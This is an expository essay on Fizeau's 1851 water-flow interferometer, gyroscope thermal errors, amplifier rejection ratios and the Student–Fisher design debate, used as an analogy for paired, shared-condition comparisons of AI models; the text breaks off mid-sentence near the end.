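# Fizeau's common-path interferometer as a model for comparing AI systems

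## Fizeau's 1851 experiment and its shared light path

A common-path interferometer splits light into two beams, sends both through the same tubes, lenses and mirrors, and then recombines them for comparison. Any disturbance in the shared parts affects both beams, so it cancels out of the comparison. In 1851 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau built one to find out whether flowing water changes the speed of the light inside it. The change he was looking for was about one part in 37 million of the light's path, so a slight temperature difference between his two tubes could have hidden it.

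Comparing two AI systems poses a similar difficulty. One model may outscore another because it is better, or because of the questions, the computers, the person or program scoring them, or chance. Fizeau's arrangement suggests testing both systems under the same conditions, and much of its vocabulary also applies to AI comparisons. An *arm* is one of the two things being compared, together with how the experimenter runs it, such as a beam of light in Fizeau's experiment or a model with its settings in an AI comparison. The *shared path* is every part of the set-up that both arms pass through. A *disturbance* is anything other than the difference under study that can change the result.

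Today "Fizeau interferometer" usually means a different device, used to test optical surfaces. Light reflects partly from a reference plate and partly from the surface under test, and the two reflections combine into a pattern that maps the surface's errors (NASA, *Guideline for Use of Fizeau Interferometer in Optical Testing*). A hollow shows up at twice its depth because the light travels into it and back. The 1851 layout is now called a Sagnac interferometer, according to Lahaye, Labastie and Mathevet (2012), *Fizeau's "aether-drag" experiment in the undergraduate laboratory*.

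### Interference and the three ether hypotheses

Light travels as a wave, and the distance from one crest to the next, the wavelength, is about half a thousandth of a millimetre for green light. When two beams from one source meet, they add up. Crest on crest gives brightness and crest on trough gives darkness, which is what physicists mean by interference. For beams of intensity $I_1$ and $I_2$, Wyant (2020), in *Modern Optical Testing*, gives the combined intensity as

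$$I = I_1 + I_2 + 2\sqrt{I_1 I_2}\,\cos(\alpha_1-\alpha_2), \qquad \alpha_1-\alpha_2 = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\times(\text{optical path difference}).$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the phases of the two beams, meaning how far along its cycle each wave is, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Optical path is distance multiplied by the refractive index $n$, the factor by which a material slows light (about 1.333 for water). The phases enter the formula only as a difference, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the brightness.

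Because the two beams meet at a slight angle, their path difference varies steadily across the field of view, and the observer sees a row of bright and dark bands, called fringes. Delaying one beam by one more wavelength moves the row sideways by one band. The *fringe shift* is this movement measured in band widths, so a shift of 0.23 means the pattern has moved just under a quarter of a band.

Physicists of the time supposed that light waves needed a medium to travel in, the ether, and they disagreed about what the ether does inside a moving body. Fizeau, in *The Hypotheses Relating to the Luminous Æther*, reduced the possibilities to three. The ether might stay put and take no notice of the body. It might stick to the body's molecules and move with them completely. Or, as Augustin Fresnel had proposed in 1818, the body might carry only a part of it along. If $c$ is the speed of light in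 a vacuum and $v$ the speed of the water, then light moving in the same direction as the water should travel at

$$\frac{c}{n} + f v,$$

with $f=0$ for no drag, $f=1$ for full drag, and $f = 1-1/n^2$ for Fresnel's partial drag. For water Fresnel's fraction is about 0.44.

Each view had an argument in its favor in 1851. Fresnel had designed his fraction to explain why François Arago, in 1810, could find no effect of the earth's motion on the way a prism bends starlight. George Gabriel Stokes, in the 1840s, found it implausible that the earth could move through a rigid ether without disturbing it, and worked out a theory in which the earth drags the ether along. Janssen and Stachel (2004) explain in *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* that the earlier experiments could not decide the matter, because in all of them Fresnel's fraction only cancelled some other effect, so nobody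 saw anything. Fizeau's experiment was the one in which the fraction should produce a visible movement.

Fizeau could not measure the speed of light directly in still water and then in flowing water, because the two speeds would differ by only a few metres per second out of about 225 million. Two years earlier, he had used a toothed wheel to make the first measurement of light's speed on the ground, but methods like that were far too coarse to detect such a small change. He needed to measure a difference between two beams.

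### The route of the light

The light took the following course through the apparatus.

1. Sunlight entered the side of a telescope close to its focus. A half-transparent mirror at 45° turned it towards the telescope's main lens, which made the rays parallel.
2. The parallel light met two slits 9 mm apart. Each slit let a narrow beam into one of two glass tubes that lay side by side, 1.487 m long and 5.3 mm wide on the inside, full of water.
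3. At the far end both beams entered a second telescope, whose lens brought them together on a flat mirror at its focus.
4. The mirror sent them back with their sides exchanged. The beam that had gone out through the right-hand tube came back through the left-hand one, and the other beam did the reverse.
5. Both beams passed the slits again, re-entered the first telescope, went through the half-transparent mirror and met in front of an eyepiece with a ruled scale, where Fizeau watched the fringes.

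The two beams therefore followed the same route and differed only in direction.

That direction mattered because the water was moving. Each tube ran between two flasks, and compressed air at about two atmospheres drove the water from one flask to the other, in opposite directions in the two tubes. If the water flowed away from the observer on the right and towards him on the left, the beam that set out on the right travelled with the current on its way out and, after crossing over at the mirror, on its way back. The other beam travelled against the current in both tubes.

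An interferometer whose beams take separate routes is easily disturbed by temperature differences and vibration. In 1881 the American physicist Albert Michelson built one to look for the earth's motion through the ether. His experiment needed two beams at right angles, so each ran out and back along its own brass bar, about a metre long. Michelson calculated in *The relative motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous ether* that if one bar were a hundredth of a degree warmer than the other, the fringes would move three times as far as the effect he was looking for would move them. Vibration was a bigger problem and kept him from measuring the fringes in Berlin until after midnight, and then only at intervals. He moved the apparatus to a cellar at the observatory in Potsdam, but people stamping on the pavement 100 metres away still made the fringes disappear.

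Fizeau's measurement would have had the same problem if each beam had passed through only one tube. Near room temperature, the refractive index of water falls by roughly 0.0001 for each degree of warming. Over the tubes' length of 1.487 m, a temperature difference of a thousandth of a degree between them would move the fringes by about a quarter of a band, about twice the shift that the flowing water would cause in a single passage.

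### Deriving the shift

Call the phase that each beam would gather in a perfectly calm apparatus $\varphi_0$. Now let something go wrong somewhere along the route. A patch of one tube warms up, say, and adds a phase $D$ to any light that crosses it. One beam crosses the patch on its way out and the other on its way home, so both pick up $D$. The flow acts with opposite signs, taking a phase $S$ from the beam that runs with the current and giving it to the beam that runs against it. The two totals are

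$$\varphi_{\text{with}} = \varphi_0 + D - S, \qquad \varphi_{\text{against}} = \varphi_0 + D + S,$$

and the difference between them is $2S$. The disturbance is gone and the signal has doubled. $D$ need not be small, and the experimenter need not know its size or its cause. It only has to be equal for the two beams.

That equality would fail if the disturbance changed between the passage of one beam and the passage of the other. The two tubes together held 2.97 m of water, which light crosses in about 13 nanoseconds. A vibration of 100 cycles per second gets through about a millionth of a cycle in that time, and a drift in temperature through far less. As far as the light is concerned, slow disturbances of this kind are frozen. (The general conditions for cancellation, of which this is one, belong to the next section.)

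To find the size of $S$, take the time each beam needs for a length $2L$ of water, where $L$ is the length of one tube. With the current it is $2L/(c/n+fv)$, and against the current $2L/(c/n-fv)$. Since $v$ is minute next to $c$, the difference is very nearly

$$\Delta t = \frac{4L\,f v\,n^2}{c^2}.$$

Light makes $c/\lambda$ oscillations per second, so multiplying by $c/\lambda$ turns the delay into a number of bands:

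$$\text{fringe shift} = \frac{4 L v\, f n^2}{\lambda c}.$$

Under full drag $fn^2$ is simply $n^2$, or 1.78. Under Fresnel's partial drag it is $n^2-1$, or 0.78, and the shift becomes

$$\frac{4Lv(n^2-1)}{\lambda c}.$$

Putting in $L = 1.487$ m, $v = 7.069$ m/s, $\lambda = 526$ nm and the modern value of $c$ gives 0.21 of a band for partial drag and 0.47 for full drag. Fizeau's figures were 0.20 and 0.46. Working backwards from his numbers suggests that he used a speed of light 2 or 3 per cent too high, which accounts for the gap.

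These are the shifts that appear when still water starts to move. If the experimenter then reverses both currents, the beam that was travelling with the water now travels against it, and the fringes move to the other side of their resting position by the same distance. The movement from one extreme to the other, which Fizeau called the double displacement, is twice as large and so easier to read on a scale. The experimenter also doesn't need to measure the resting position, because any constant offset is the same at both extremes and cancels.

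### Fizeau's results and checks

When the water moved, so did the fringes. Fizeau, in *Hypotheses on Luminous Ether*, the fuller memoir that he published in 1859, reported that they stayed sharp and shifted sideways as a body, by an amount roughly proportional to the speed of the water. He could already see the shift at 2 metres per second and could measure it well between 4 and 7. In one case a band covered five divisions of the scale and moved 1.2 divisions to the right, then 1.2 to the left when he reversed the flow. The average of nineteen readings was 0.23 of a band, or 0.46 for the double displacement. (The short paper of 1851 gives the water's speed as 7.069 metres per second and the memoir as 7.059, a difference too small to matter.)

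The table sets the double displacements that Fizeau calculated beside those he observed. Its last column belongs to an earlier experiment with moving air.

| | Water at 7.07 m/s | Air at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No drag | 0 | 0 |
| Full drag | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Fresnel's partial drag | 0.40 | 0.000465 |
| Observed | 0.46 | no visible shift |

Any movement at all in water rules out an ether that ignores the water. Full drag fails on size. None of the nineteen single readings, which ran from 0.167 to 0.307, came near the 0.46 that full drag requires for a single displacement. (That this equals the observed double displacement is a coincidence, and an easy one to trip over.)

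Partial drag predicts a shift of 0.20, which is much closer to the measured 0.23, but chance does not explain the remaining gap. The scatter of the readings implies a standard error of about 0.008 in their average, and the gap is more than three times that. Fizeau thought he had underestimated the water's speed. He had divided the volume flowing per second by the cross-section of the tube, which gives an average, but his slits admitted light only near the middle, where water runs faster than it does along the walls. Nobody had yet established how speed varies across a tube, so he made a reasonable guess from measurements on open canals. He supposed that the true speed was 10, 15 or 20 per cent above the average, which raised the predictions to 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24. Comparing beams that shared a path could not reveal this error, because it lay in his estimate of the water's speed, the cause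 of the shift he was measuring.

Fizeau also guarded against his own expectations, because "the influence of any preconception is always to be feared", as the memoir's English translation, *On the Effect of the Motion of a Body upon the Velocity*, puts it. Reading a small movement by eye took a good deal of judgement, and he had to read quickly because the displacement stayed at its maximum only briefly. He therefore kept changing the width of the fringes, the speed of the water and even the divisions of the scale so that he could not predict the reading.

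Fizeau also made two checks on the apparatus itself. Water forced through narrow tubes shakes them, and this shaking is a more serious source of error than footsteps or warm air because it starts with the flow and may reverse with it. If it bent a lens mount or moved a slit, the result could look just like the effect under study, and reversing the current would not separate the two. Fizeau mounted the tubes and flasks separately from the telescopes so that the flow could shake only the tubes. He then moved the tubes on purpose and saw no change in the fringes.

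He tested the cancellation just as directly, by introducing differences far larger than any he feared. He placed a thick piece of glass in front of one slit. He also filled one tube with water and left the other full of air. In an instrument with one beam per tube, the second of these would put the beams out of step by more than 900,000 wavelengths, and with sunlight no fringes would survive at all. In Fizeau's instrument, he reported, neither change moved the fringes in the least. (Checks of this kind on comparisons of AI systems come up later, together with null tests.)

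Fizeau experimented with air before water, and before he had thought of the returning mirror. A bellows drove air in opposite directions through two copper tubes, and each beam passed once through only one tube. To distinguish the effect of motion from an accidental difference between the tubes, he observed twice, swapping the light source and the eyepiece the second time. An accidental difference in density would shift the fringes towards the same tube both times, whereas the motion of the air would shift them towards one tube and then the other. He saw no shift, and he estimated that he would have noticed one as small as a fourteenth of a band. Air bends light so little that Fresnel's fraction is almost zero for it, so partial drag predicts a shift far too small to see. The air result is strong evidence against full drag, but Fizeau needed water to distinguish partial drag from no drag.

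In a published experiment with a moving body, Jacques Babinet had found no effect where Fresnel's law appeared to require one. Fizeau noticed that the light in Babinet's apparatus reflected from a moving mirror, which also alters the difference between the beams. He calculated the effects of the moving body and the mirror separately and found they were nearly equal and opposite, so the mirror had cancelled the effect Babinet was looking for.

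Fizeau thought that his result made it necessary to accept Fresnel's law for the change in speed, but he called Fresnel's picture of the ether extraordinary and wanted further proofs before anyone took it for a description of reality. Later work justified his caution. Janssen and Stachel recount how Wilhelm Veltmann showed in the early 1870s that the fraction applies to each colour of light separately. Since $n$ varies with colour, a piece of glass would have to drag along a different amount of ether for every colour at once, which made Fresnel's mechanism untenable even though his formula still held.

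### The repetitions of 1886 and 2012

For thirty-five years nobody reproduced the experiment, and doubts about it were common. Michelson and the chemist Edward Morley took it up in 1886, before a new attempt at Michelson's own ether measurement. They asked other physicists for their objections and got no answer, so they drew up their own list. In *Influence of Motion of the Medium on the Velocity of Light*, they objected that the light was faint, that the flow lasted only an instant, and that the speed in the middle of the tube was a guess. Their most serious objection was that Fizeau's beams followed equivalent paths, not identical ones. When they had put a glass plate in front of one beam and tilted it slightly, the fringes had moved.

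That seems to conflict with Fizeau's report that thick glass had no effect, but both observations may be right. A plate square to the light delays both beams equally, while a tilted one also shifts them sideways, so they may no longer follow exactly the same path. If so, Fizeau's beams shared a path closely enough to cancel the effect of a change in density, but they were less well protected against a bent window.

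Michelson and Morley replaced the two slits with a half-silvered surface, which sent part of the light round a loop in one direction and the rest round the same loop in the other. Putting a tilted plate or a lighted match in the beam changed the width or slant of the fringes but did not move the centre of the middle one. Their brass tubes were 28 mm across and a little over 3 m long in the first series of measurements, and a little over 6 m long in the later ones. The tubes rested on a wooden frame that did not touch the optics. A tank in the attic, about 23 m above, kept the water running for three minutes at a time, long enough to reverse the flow repeatedly and take several readings in each direction. Fizeau had guessed at the water's speed in the middle of the tube. Michelson and Morley measured it with a small pressure gauge and found it to be 1.165 times the average. Applying the same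 factor to Fizeau's prediction would raise it from 0.20 to just under 0.24, though his tubes were much narrower.

Michelson and Morley found that light takes on 0.434 of the water's speed, with a possible error of 0.02. Fresnel's formula gives 0.437. After they adjusted for tube length and water speed, their results from long and short tubes agreed to within about 3 per cent, which would be unlikely if some constant distortion were affecting the measurements. In air moving at 25 metres per second, they found a shift smaller than their error of observation. They judged Fizeau's result "essentially correct".

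Relativity accounts for the fraction without any ether, because speeds do not simply add. Light that moves at $c/n$ relative to the water moves at $(c/n+v)/(1+v/nc)$ relative to the laboratory. Max Laue showed in 1907 that for slow water this is almost exactly $c/n+v(1-1/n^2)$.

The 2012 student version needed only a cheap green laser, two copper pipes, each 2 m long with an 8 mm bore, tap water and a webcam without its lens. Lahaye and colleagues plotted the phase difference against the speed of the water and found a slope of 0.274 ± 0.003 radians per metre per second, where $2\pi$ radians corresponds to a shift of one band. Simply adding the speeds, which amounts to full drag, predicts 0.563. Relativity predicts 0.248, or 0.299 after corrections for the faster water mid-pipe and the slight dependence of $n$ on colour. The measured slope is about 8 per cent below the corrected figure. This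 gap is much larger than the quoted ±0.003, which covers only the scatter of the points. Lahaye and colleagues attributed most of the uncertainty to their flow meter, which they had calibrated to about 5 per cent with a bucket and a stopwatch.

Lahaye and colleagues first held the pipes apart from the optical table, as Fizeau had, then clamped them to it and found the measurements no worse. Below 1 metre per second, irregular turbulence in the water made the picture too unstable to use. They could not measure still water because closing a valve changed the pressure and bent the soft tubing until the light no longer came out properly. Pressure changes also altered the width of the bands by up to 5 per cent over the whole range of speeds. This had little effect on the measurements, because the two beams travelled equal distances and the middle band stays in place when the others spread. If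 the routes had differed by 10,000 wavelengths, a change of one part in 10,000 in the spacing would have moved the whole visible pattern sideways by a full band, about four times the shift that Fizeau measured. With compressed air in the pipes, at speeds of up to about 35 metres per second, the shifts agreed with relativity and ruled out full drag, but they rose and fell with speed in a way the team could not explain.

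## When a shared path cancels a disturbance

A warm patch in one of Fizeau's tubes added the same phase to both beams, so it dropped out when he compared them. The same arithmetic applies to any two arms that share their conditions. Call their readings $Y_A$ and $Y_B$, and split each reading into three parts:

$$Y_A = \mu_A + D + I_A, \qquad Y_B = \mu_B + D + I_B.$$

Here $\mu$ is what an arm would read if nothing disturbed it, $D$ is the effect that the disturbance has on both arms, and $I$ is any further effect that it has on that arm alone. Subtracting gives

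$$Y_A - Y_B = (\mu_A-\mu_B) + (I_A - I_B).$$

$D$ cancels, but the term $I_A - I_B$ remains whenever a disturbance affects the two arms by different amounts. Statisticians call this unequal effect an *interaction*. The experimenter cannot distinguish the remaining term from a real difference between the arms in a single comparison.

Fibre-optic gyroscopes, which aircraft and submarines use to sense rotation, obey the same equations. They send two beams in opposite directions round a coil of glass fibre. When the coil turns, one beam has slightly further to go, and the two come out of step (the Sagnac effect). Schiller (2013), in *Feasibility of giant fiber-optic gyroscopes*, considered making one from 500 km of buried telephone cable. Each beam would gather a phase of about three trillion radians, and the earth's rotation would put the beams out of step by only about 800,000 radians. Subtracting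 one beam's phase from the other's removes the phase they share and leaves the difference caused by rotation. It also leaves an interaction, caused by uneven warming of the ground, which Schiller put at about 22 radians.

Twenty-two radians would hardly matter for measuring how fast the earth turns, but Schiller wanted to follow tiny changes in that speed. The best existing instrument could already detect a change of one part in 100 million. In the 500 km loop, such a change would amount to 0.008 radians, so the interaction would hide it.

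A shared path gives the right answer under four conditions:

1. The same disturbance reaches both arms.
2. Both arms respond to it equally.
3. Its effect adds to each arm's value, so that it has the same size whether that value is high or low.
4. The difference under study is not itself part of the shared path.

If any of the first three fails, an interaction appears. If the last one fails, the experimenter loses the signal along with the disturbance. Fizeau's instrument, for example, could not measure how warming changes the refractive index of water, because both beams pass through the same warm water.

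### Heat in a fibre-optic gyroscope

The two beams in a gyroscope pass through all the same glass, but not at the same time. *A Novel Method to Eliminate the Symmetry Dependence of Fiber Coils* (Senol, Yertutanol and colleagues, 2023) uses a coil of 1,037 m, which light takes about 5 microseconds to cross. The beams enter at opposite ends and meet in the middle, so glass near either end carries one beam at the start of those 5 microseconds and the other at the end. If the coil is warming by 0.2°C a minute, that glass gets about 17 billionths of a degree warmer between the two passes. This is enough to produce a false rotation reading, an error called the Shupe effect after David Shupe, who described it in 1980.

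For a fibre of length $L$, Schiller gives the false phase as

$$\Phi_T \approx \frac{n\omega}{c^2}\left(\frac{dn}{dT}+n\alpha\right)\int_0^L (2l-L)\,\frac{dT(l)}{dt}\,dl,$$

where $l$ is the distance from one end, $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the light, $dn/dT$ is the change in refractive index per degree and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the glass expands. The factor $2l-L$ comes from the delay between the two passages. It is negative in one half of the fibre, zero in the middle and positive in the other half. If the whole fibre warms at one rate, the two halves cancel and there is no error. The trouble comes from uneven warming, as when heat reaches the outside of a coil before the inside.

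The halves also cancel if each piece of fibre warms at the same rate as its counterpart on the other side of the midpoint. Manufacturers therefore wind the coil so that these counterparts lie close together. Call a layer from one half of the fibre A and a layer from the other half B. Senol and colleagues heated coils with four different windings by 0.2°C a minute and measured these errors:

| Order of the layers | False rotation, degrees per hour |
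|---|---|
| AB | 1.755 |
| ABBA | 0.356 |
| ABBABAAB | 0.126 |
| The next doubling of the pattern | 0.021 |

In Ankara, the same instrument read the earth's rotation as 9.6 degrees per hour. The simplest winding produced an error of 18 per cent of that reading, and the most elaborate about 0.2 per cent. The improvement depended on getting the midpoint right. When the most elaborate coil was 10 m out of balance, its error rose to 1.7 degrees per hour. Under faster heating of 4°C a minute, the error reached 18 degrees per hour, nearly twice the reading for the earth's rotation.

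Senol and colleagues also found a way to measure the error instead of preventing it. Turning the coil over reversed the sign of the true rotation but not of the thermal error, so adding the two readings cancelled the rotation and left twice the error. Because a gyroscope can't be turned over repeatedly in flight, they proposed adding a second coil, mounted upside down. The thermal errors of two such coils stayed in a ratio of about 3 to 1 at all three heating rates they tried. Using that ratio, they could calculate the error from the two readings and subtract it, reducing it from about 2 degrees per hour to 0.05. The correction depends on the accuracy of the ratio, which they had to measure beforehand under a known rotation.

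A third approach is to weaken the disturbance. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation-grade interferometric air-core antiresonant fibre optic gyroscope with enhanced thermal stability*, used a hollow fibre in which light travels through air. Heat changed the light's phase about 14 times less than in ordinary glass fibre, and from the fibre's properties they expected the gyroscope's thermal error to fall about thirtyfold. They warned that the winding and glue would take away some of this gain, and the finished gyroscope was 7 to 11 times less sensitive to heat than a conventional one of the same size. They also wound the coil in the ABBA order, because even a weaker disturbance leaves an interaction if it reaches the two beams unevenly.

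Timing can spoil a comparison of AI systems in the same way. If an engineer tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, a software update on Monday night affects only the second test, even though both tests run on the same server.

### Unequal responses

Even a disturbance that reaches both arms at the same instant leaves something behind if one arm is more sensitive to it. Electrical engineers have a standard measure for this. A differential amplifier takes in two voltages and is supposed to amplify only the difference between them, so that interference picked up by both wires cancels. Real amplifiers also let through a little of what the wires have in common:

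$$V_{\text{out}} = A_d\,(V_1 - V_2) + A_c\,\frac{V_1+V_2}{2}.$$

The common-mode rejection ratio is $A_d/A_c$, the amplification of the difference divided by the amplification of the common part. In a perfect amplifier it would be infinite. In practice it depends on how well the resistors on the two sides match. Brand, in *Increasing the Common-Mode Rejection Ratio of Differential Amplifiers*, gives the limit that they set as

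$$\text{rejection ratio} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(G+1)}{\Delta R/R},$$

where $G$ is the intended gain and $\Delta R/R$ is the mismatch between the resistors as a fraction of their value. Resistors accurate to 1 per cent can differ from each other by 2 per cent, and at a gain of 1 that gives a ratio of 50. One volt of interference on both wires then looks like a real difference of 20 millivolts. A better amplifier chip would not help, because the mismatch lies in the parts around it.

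A pair of AI models has a rejection ratio too. Suppose an awkwardly worded set of instructions lowers one model's test score by 6 points and another's by 4. The average loss is 5 points and the two losses differ by 2, so the ratio is only 2.5. Anyone who saw only the scores would mistake those 2 points for a difference in ability. Manufacturers print the ratio on an amplifier's data sheet, but for two models an experimenter has to find it by changing the wording and seeing whether the gap between their scores changes.

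### Effects that do not add

Test scores create another problem because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose the log-odds of a model answering a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so a log-odds of 0 means a 50 per cent chance. In the table below, one model is half a log-odds unit better than the other, and the hard questions are 3 units harder than the medium ones for both models.

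| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium questions | 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Hard questions | 4.7% | 7.6% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Half of each, averaged | 27% | 35% | 8 | 0.35 |

Harder questions reduced the gap between the two models from 12 percentage points to 3, although neither model changed and both faced the same increase in difficulty. The increase lowered both models' log-odds by the same amount, so it cancelled out when their log-odds were compared. It did not cancel out in percentages, where the weaker model lost 45 points and the stronger one 55. The order of the two models is the same on both scales, because the model with the higher log-odds also has the higher percentage.

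Comparing percentage-point gaps across tests can easily mislead. A 5-point lead on the hard questions (9.7 against 4.7 per cent) is a difference of almost 0.8 in log-odds, while a 10-point lead on the medium ones (60 against 50 per cent) is a difference of only 0.4.

Converting scores to log-odds removes this kind of interaction, but only if the conversion is done separately at each level of difficulty. In the last row of the table, scores from the two sorts of question are averaged before conversion, and the gap comes out at 0.35 instead of 0.5. The conversion also cannot correct for an unequal response like the one to the awkward instructions, where the models really do react differently.

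Fizeau measured the position of his fringes, which shifts in proportion to the difference in phase. If he had measured the brightness at one fixed point instead, the same change in phase would have changed the reading a lot at a point midway between the centers of a dark band and a bright one, but hardly at all at the center of a bright band.

### Randomising and adjusting

When two arms cannot share a condition, an experimenter can assign it at random, so that over many trials neither arm has an advantage. Or the experimenter can adjust for the disturbance by recording it, estimating its effect and subtracting that effect afterwards. In the 1930s, statisticians debated the merits of sharing, randomising and adjusting, mostly in relation to experiments on wheat and school milk.

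The milk experiment took place in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in the spring of 1930. *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment* (Senn, 2022) describes the plan. Over four months, 5,000 schoolchildren would drink raw milk, 5,000 would drink pasteurised milk and 10,000 would get none. Staff would weigh and measure them all at the start and end. Each of the 67 schools served only one kind of milk. Teachers chose the milk drinkers by ballot or alphabet, but could substitute other children if a group seemed to have too many who were well fed or badly nourished.

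The substitutions ruined the comparison. The children without milk started out bigger, by about three months' growth in weight and four months' in height, as much as a child would grow during the whole experiment. William Sealy Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", suspected that the teachers had unconsciously picked the needier children for the milk.

The children were weighed in their clothes, and Student thought the older ones wore about a pound more in February than in June. Senn notes that this would affect both groups alike, so comparing them should remove it. But Student saw that poorer children may have had fewer winter clothes to leave off by June, a point the essay *The Power of Twins* also discusses. If so, the milk drinkers, who were poorer on average, would have lost less clothing and seemed to gain more weight.

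Student's remedy was to make the things being compared share much more. In 1911 he had advised farmers to lay out their plots so that both varieties of a crop were affected "by the same causes to as nearly as possible an equal extent". In 1931 he proposed doing the same with children, using identical twins, who would share their genes, their home and their meals. A coin toss would decide which twin drank raw milk and which drank pasteurised, and both would be weighed without clothes. He believed fifty such pairs would provide more information than the 20,000 children had, at 1 or 2 per cent of the cost.

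He gave no calculation, so *The Power of Twins* supplies one. It assumes that milk adds 0.083 inches to a boy's height, and that the standard deviation of height is about 1.56 inches for unrelated boys and 0.25 for identical twins. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would then need 5,564 unrelated children in each group, or 143 pairs of twins, which is about 97 per cent fewer children. The 143 may be too high. If 0.25 inches is the spread of the differences within pairs, a test designed for pairs needs only about 73. But the calculation uses the children's heights, while the Lanarkshire staff measured each child twice and compared growth, which varies much less. A child's own starting height is already a kind of shared path, so using twins in that experiment would have reduced the number of children needed by less than 97 per cent.

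The twin trial also shows how a shared path can remove an effect of interest. Both twins would drink milk, so the benefit of milk itself would cancel, leaving only the difference between raw and pasteurised milk. Student accepted this because he assumed that milk was good for children.

Senn describes how an analyst might adjust the original data afterwards for each child's school, age and starting measurements, but doubts that this would remove the bias in who got the milk. Two children of the same height and age may still differ in how well their families eat, and an analyst can adjust for that difference only if someone recorded it.

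Student preferred careful layouts to random ones for crop trials, and he disagreed about this with Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made randomisation a principle of experimental design. Student favoured sowing two varieties in strips in the order ABBA, for the same reason that gyroscope makers wind fibre that way. If the soil improves steadily across the field, the first and fourth strips together are exactly as good as the second and third, so neither variety gets better soil.

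Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, tried this layout on a field where it should have shown no difference. They took the yields of 192 strips of a single variety of wheat and labelled them ABBA, ABBA and so on, as if there were two varieties. The "A" strips yielded 1.745 per cent more than the "B" strips. If they had tossed a coin to choose ABBA or BAAB for each group of four, the standard error would have been 0.699 per cent. The balanced layout's error was two and a half times as large, and only about one random layout in eighty would be that far off. Some pattern in the soil probably coincided with the layout of the strips.

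One field can't show how often that happens, and Student's layout might have done better on another. Fisher's stronger argument was that a balanced layout doesn't determine how to estimate the error. From the same balanced field, an experimenter could calculate a standard error of 0.659 per cent by working with groups of four or 0.897 per cent by working with pairs. In a randomised layout, the experimenter uses whichever grouping the coin was tossed for. Barbacki and Fisher added that if balanced layouts were more accurate than they looked, as Student believed, experimenters would overestimate their errors and dismiss real differences as chance. Student's side of the argument appeared in *Biometrika* in 1938, a few months after his death.

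Their figures also support combining shared conditions with random assignment. Tossing a coin for each pair of neighbouring strips gave a standard error of 0.912 per cent, and tossing one for each balanced group of four reduced it to 0.699 per cent. Student's own twin trial also combined the two, with shared conditions within each pair and a coin toss to assign the treatments. Sharing removes even unforeseen disturbances, provided that they affect both arms equally. Random assignment then keeps the remaining disturbances from systematically favouring one arm and lets the experimenter estimate their size.

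### Fizeau's parts in an AI evaluation

Most parts of Fizeau's apparatus have a counterpart in a comparison of two AI models. Two of these counterparts are the *judge*, the person or model that scores the answers, and the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory during a task.

| Fizeau's experiment | A comparison of two AI models |
|---|---|
| Two beams | Two models with their settings |
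| One source of sunlight, split in two | One set of questions, given to both |
| Tubes, lenses and mirror | Machines, harness and judge |
| Flow of the water | The difference under study, such as new training |
| A warm patch in a tube | A hard question, a slow server or a strict judge |
| Fringe shift | Difference in score |
| Still water | A model compared with itself |
| Thick glass in front of one slit | A deliberate change that should make no difference |
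| Varying the fringes so that he could not predict the reading | Hiding from the judge which model wrote which answer |

The analogy is imperfect because Fizeau treated both of his beams, one with the current and one against it, whereas an AI comparison usually treats only one arm. In Fizeau's experiment, any side effect that did not depend on the direction of the flow, such as slight warming by friction, reached both beams and cancelled. In an AI comparison, if new training makes a model's answers both more accurate and longer, and the judge likes long answers, the difference in score includes both effects. Nobody can train a model in the opposite direction to cancel the effect of length and double the effect of accuracy.

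Weak light also leaves the water unchanged, so neither beam alters the path for the other. Intense beams slightly change the refractive index of the glass they pass through, and Schiller had to include a term for this, the Kerr effect, in the phase of each beam. People change far more, because someone who has just worked with one AI system brings that experience to the next, an effect known as carry-over. Software can also change if the first model's run fills a disk or leaves files that the second model encounters.

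The last mismatch is in when the subtraction happens. Fizeau's beams combined before he measured anything, so he took a single reading of the difference. Most AI evaluations produce two scores, each with its own random error, and subtract them later. If each score is uncertain by 1 point and the errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by about 1.4 points. Scoring also loses information, because a question that both models fail counts as a tie even if one of them was nearly right. A judge who reads the two answers side by side and picks the better one comes closer to Fizeau's arrangement, because the comparison happens before any score is recorded.

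## Giving both systems the same questions and the same random draws

Questions are the easiest part of the path for two AI models to share. If both answer the same 500 questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of its effect drops out of the difference between them. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. This average equals the difference between the two overall scores, so pairing changes the margin of error but not the measured gap.

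Let $A$ and $B$ be the two models' scores on a question picked at random. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Dividing $\mathrm{Var}(A-B)$ by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

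Suppose each model gets half of 500 questions right, which means a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

| Correlation between the two models' scores | Standard error of the gap | Questions on which they differ | Questions per model for the same precision without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 250 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 125 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 point | 25 | 5,000 |

A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error to be taken seriously. Without pairing, a lead of 4 points on this test could easily be luck. With pairing and a correlation of 0.9, the same lead is four standard errors from zero. As the third column shows, only the questions on which the models disagree add noise, because a question that both get right or both get wrong contributes zero to the difference.

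Paired tests are old, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) seems to be the first full statement of the method for language models. Miller treats the questions on a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Each score has a part that depends on the question and a random part, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the models draw their answers independently, their random parts are uncorrelated, and the covariance between their scores comes entirely from overlap in which questions are hard for each model. Even unrelated models usually have some overlap, so Miller describes the gain from pairing as free.

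The same reasoning tells an experimenter how many questions to use:

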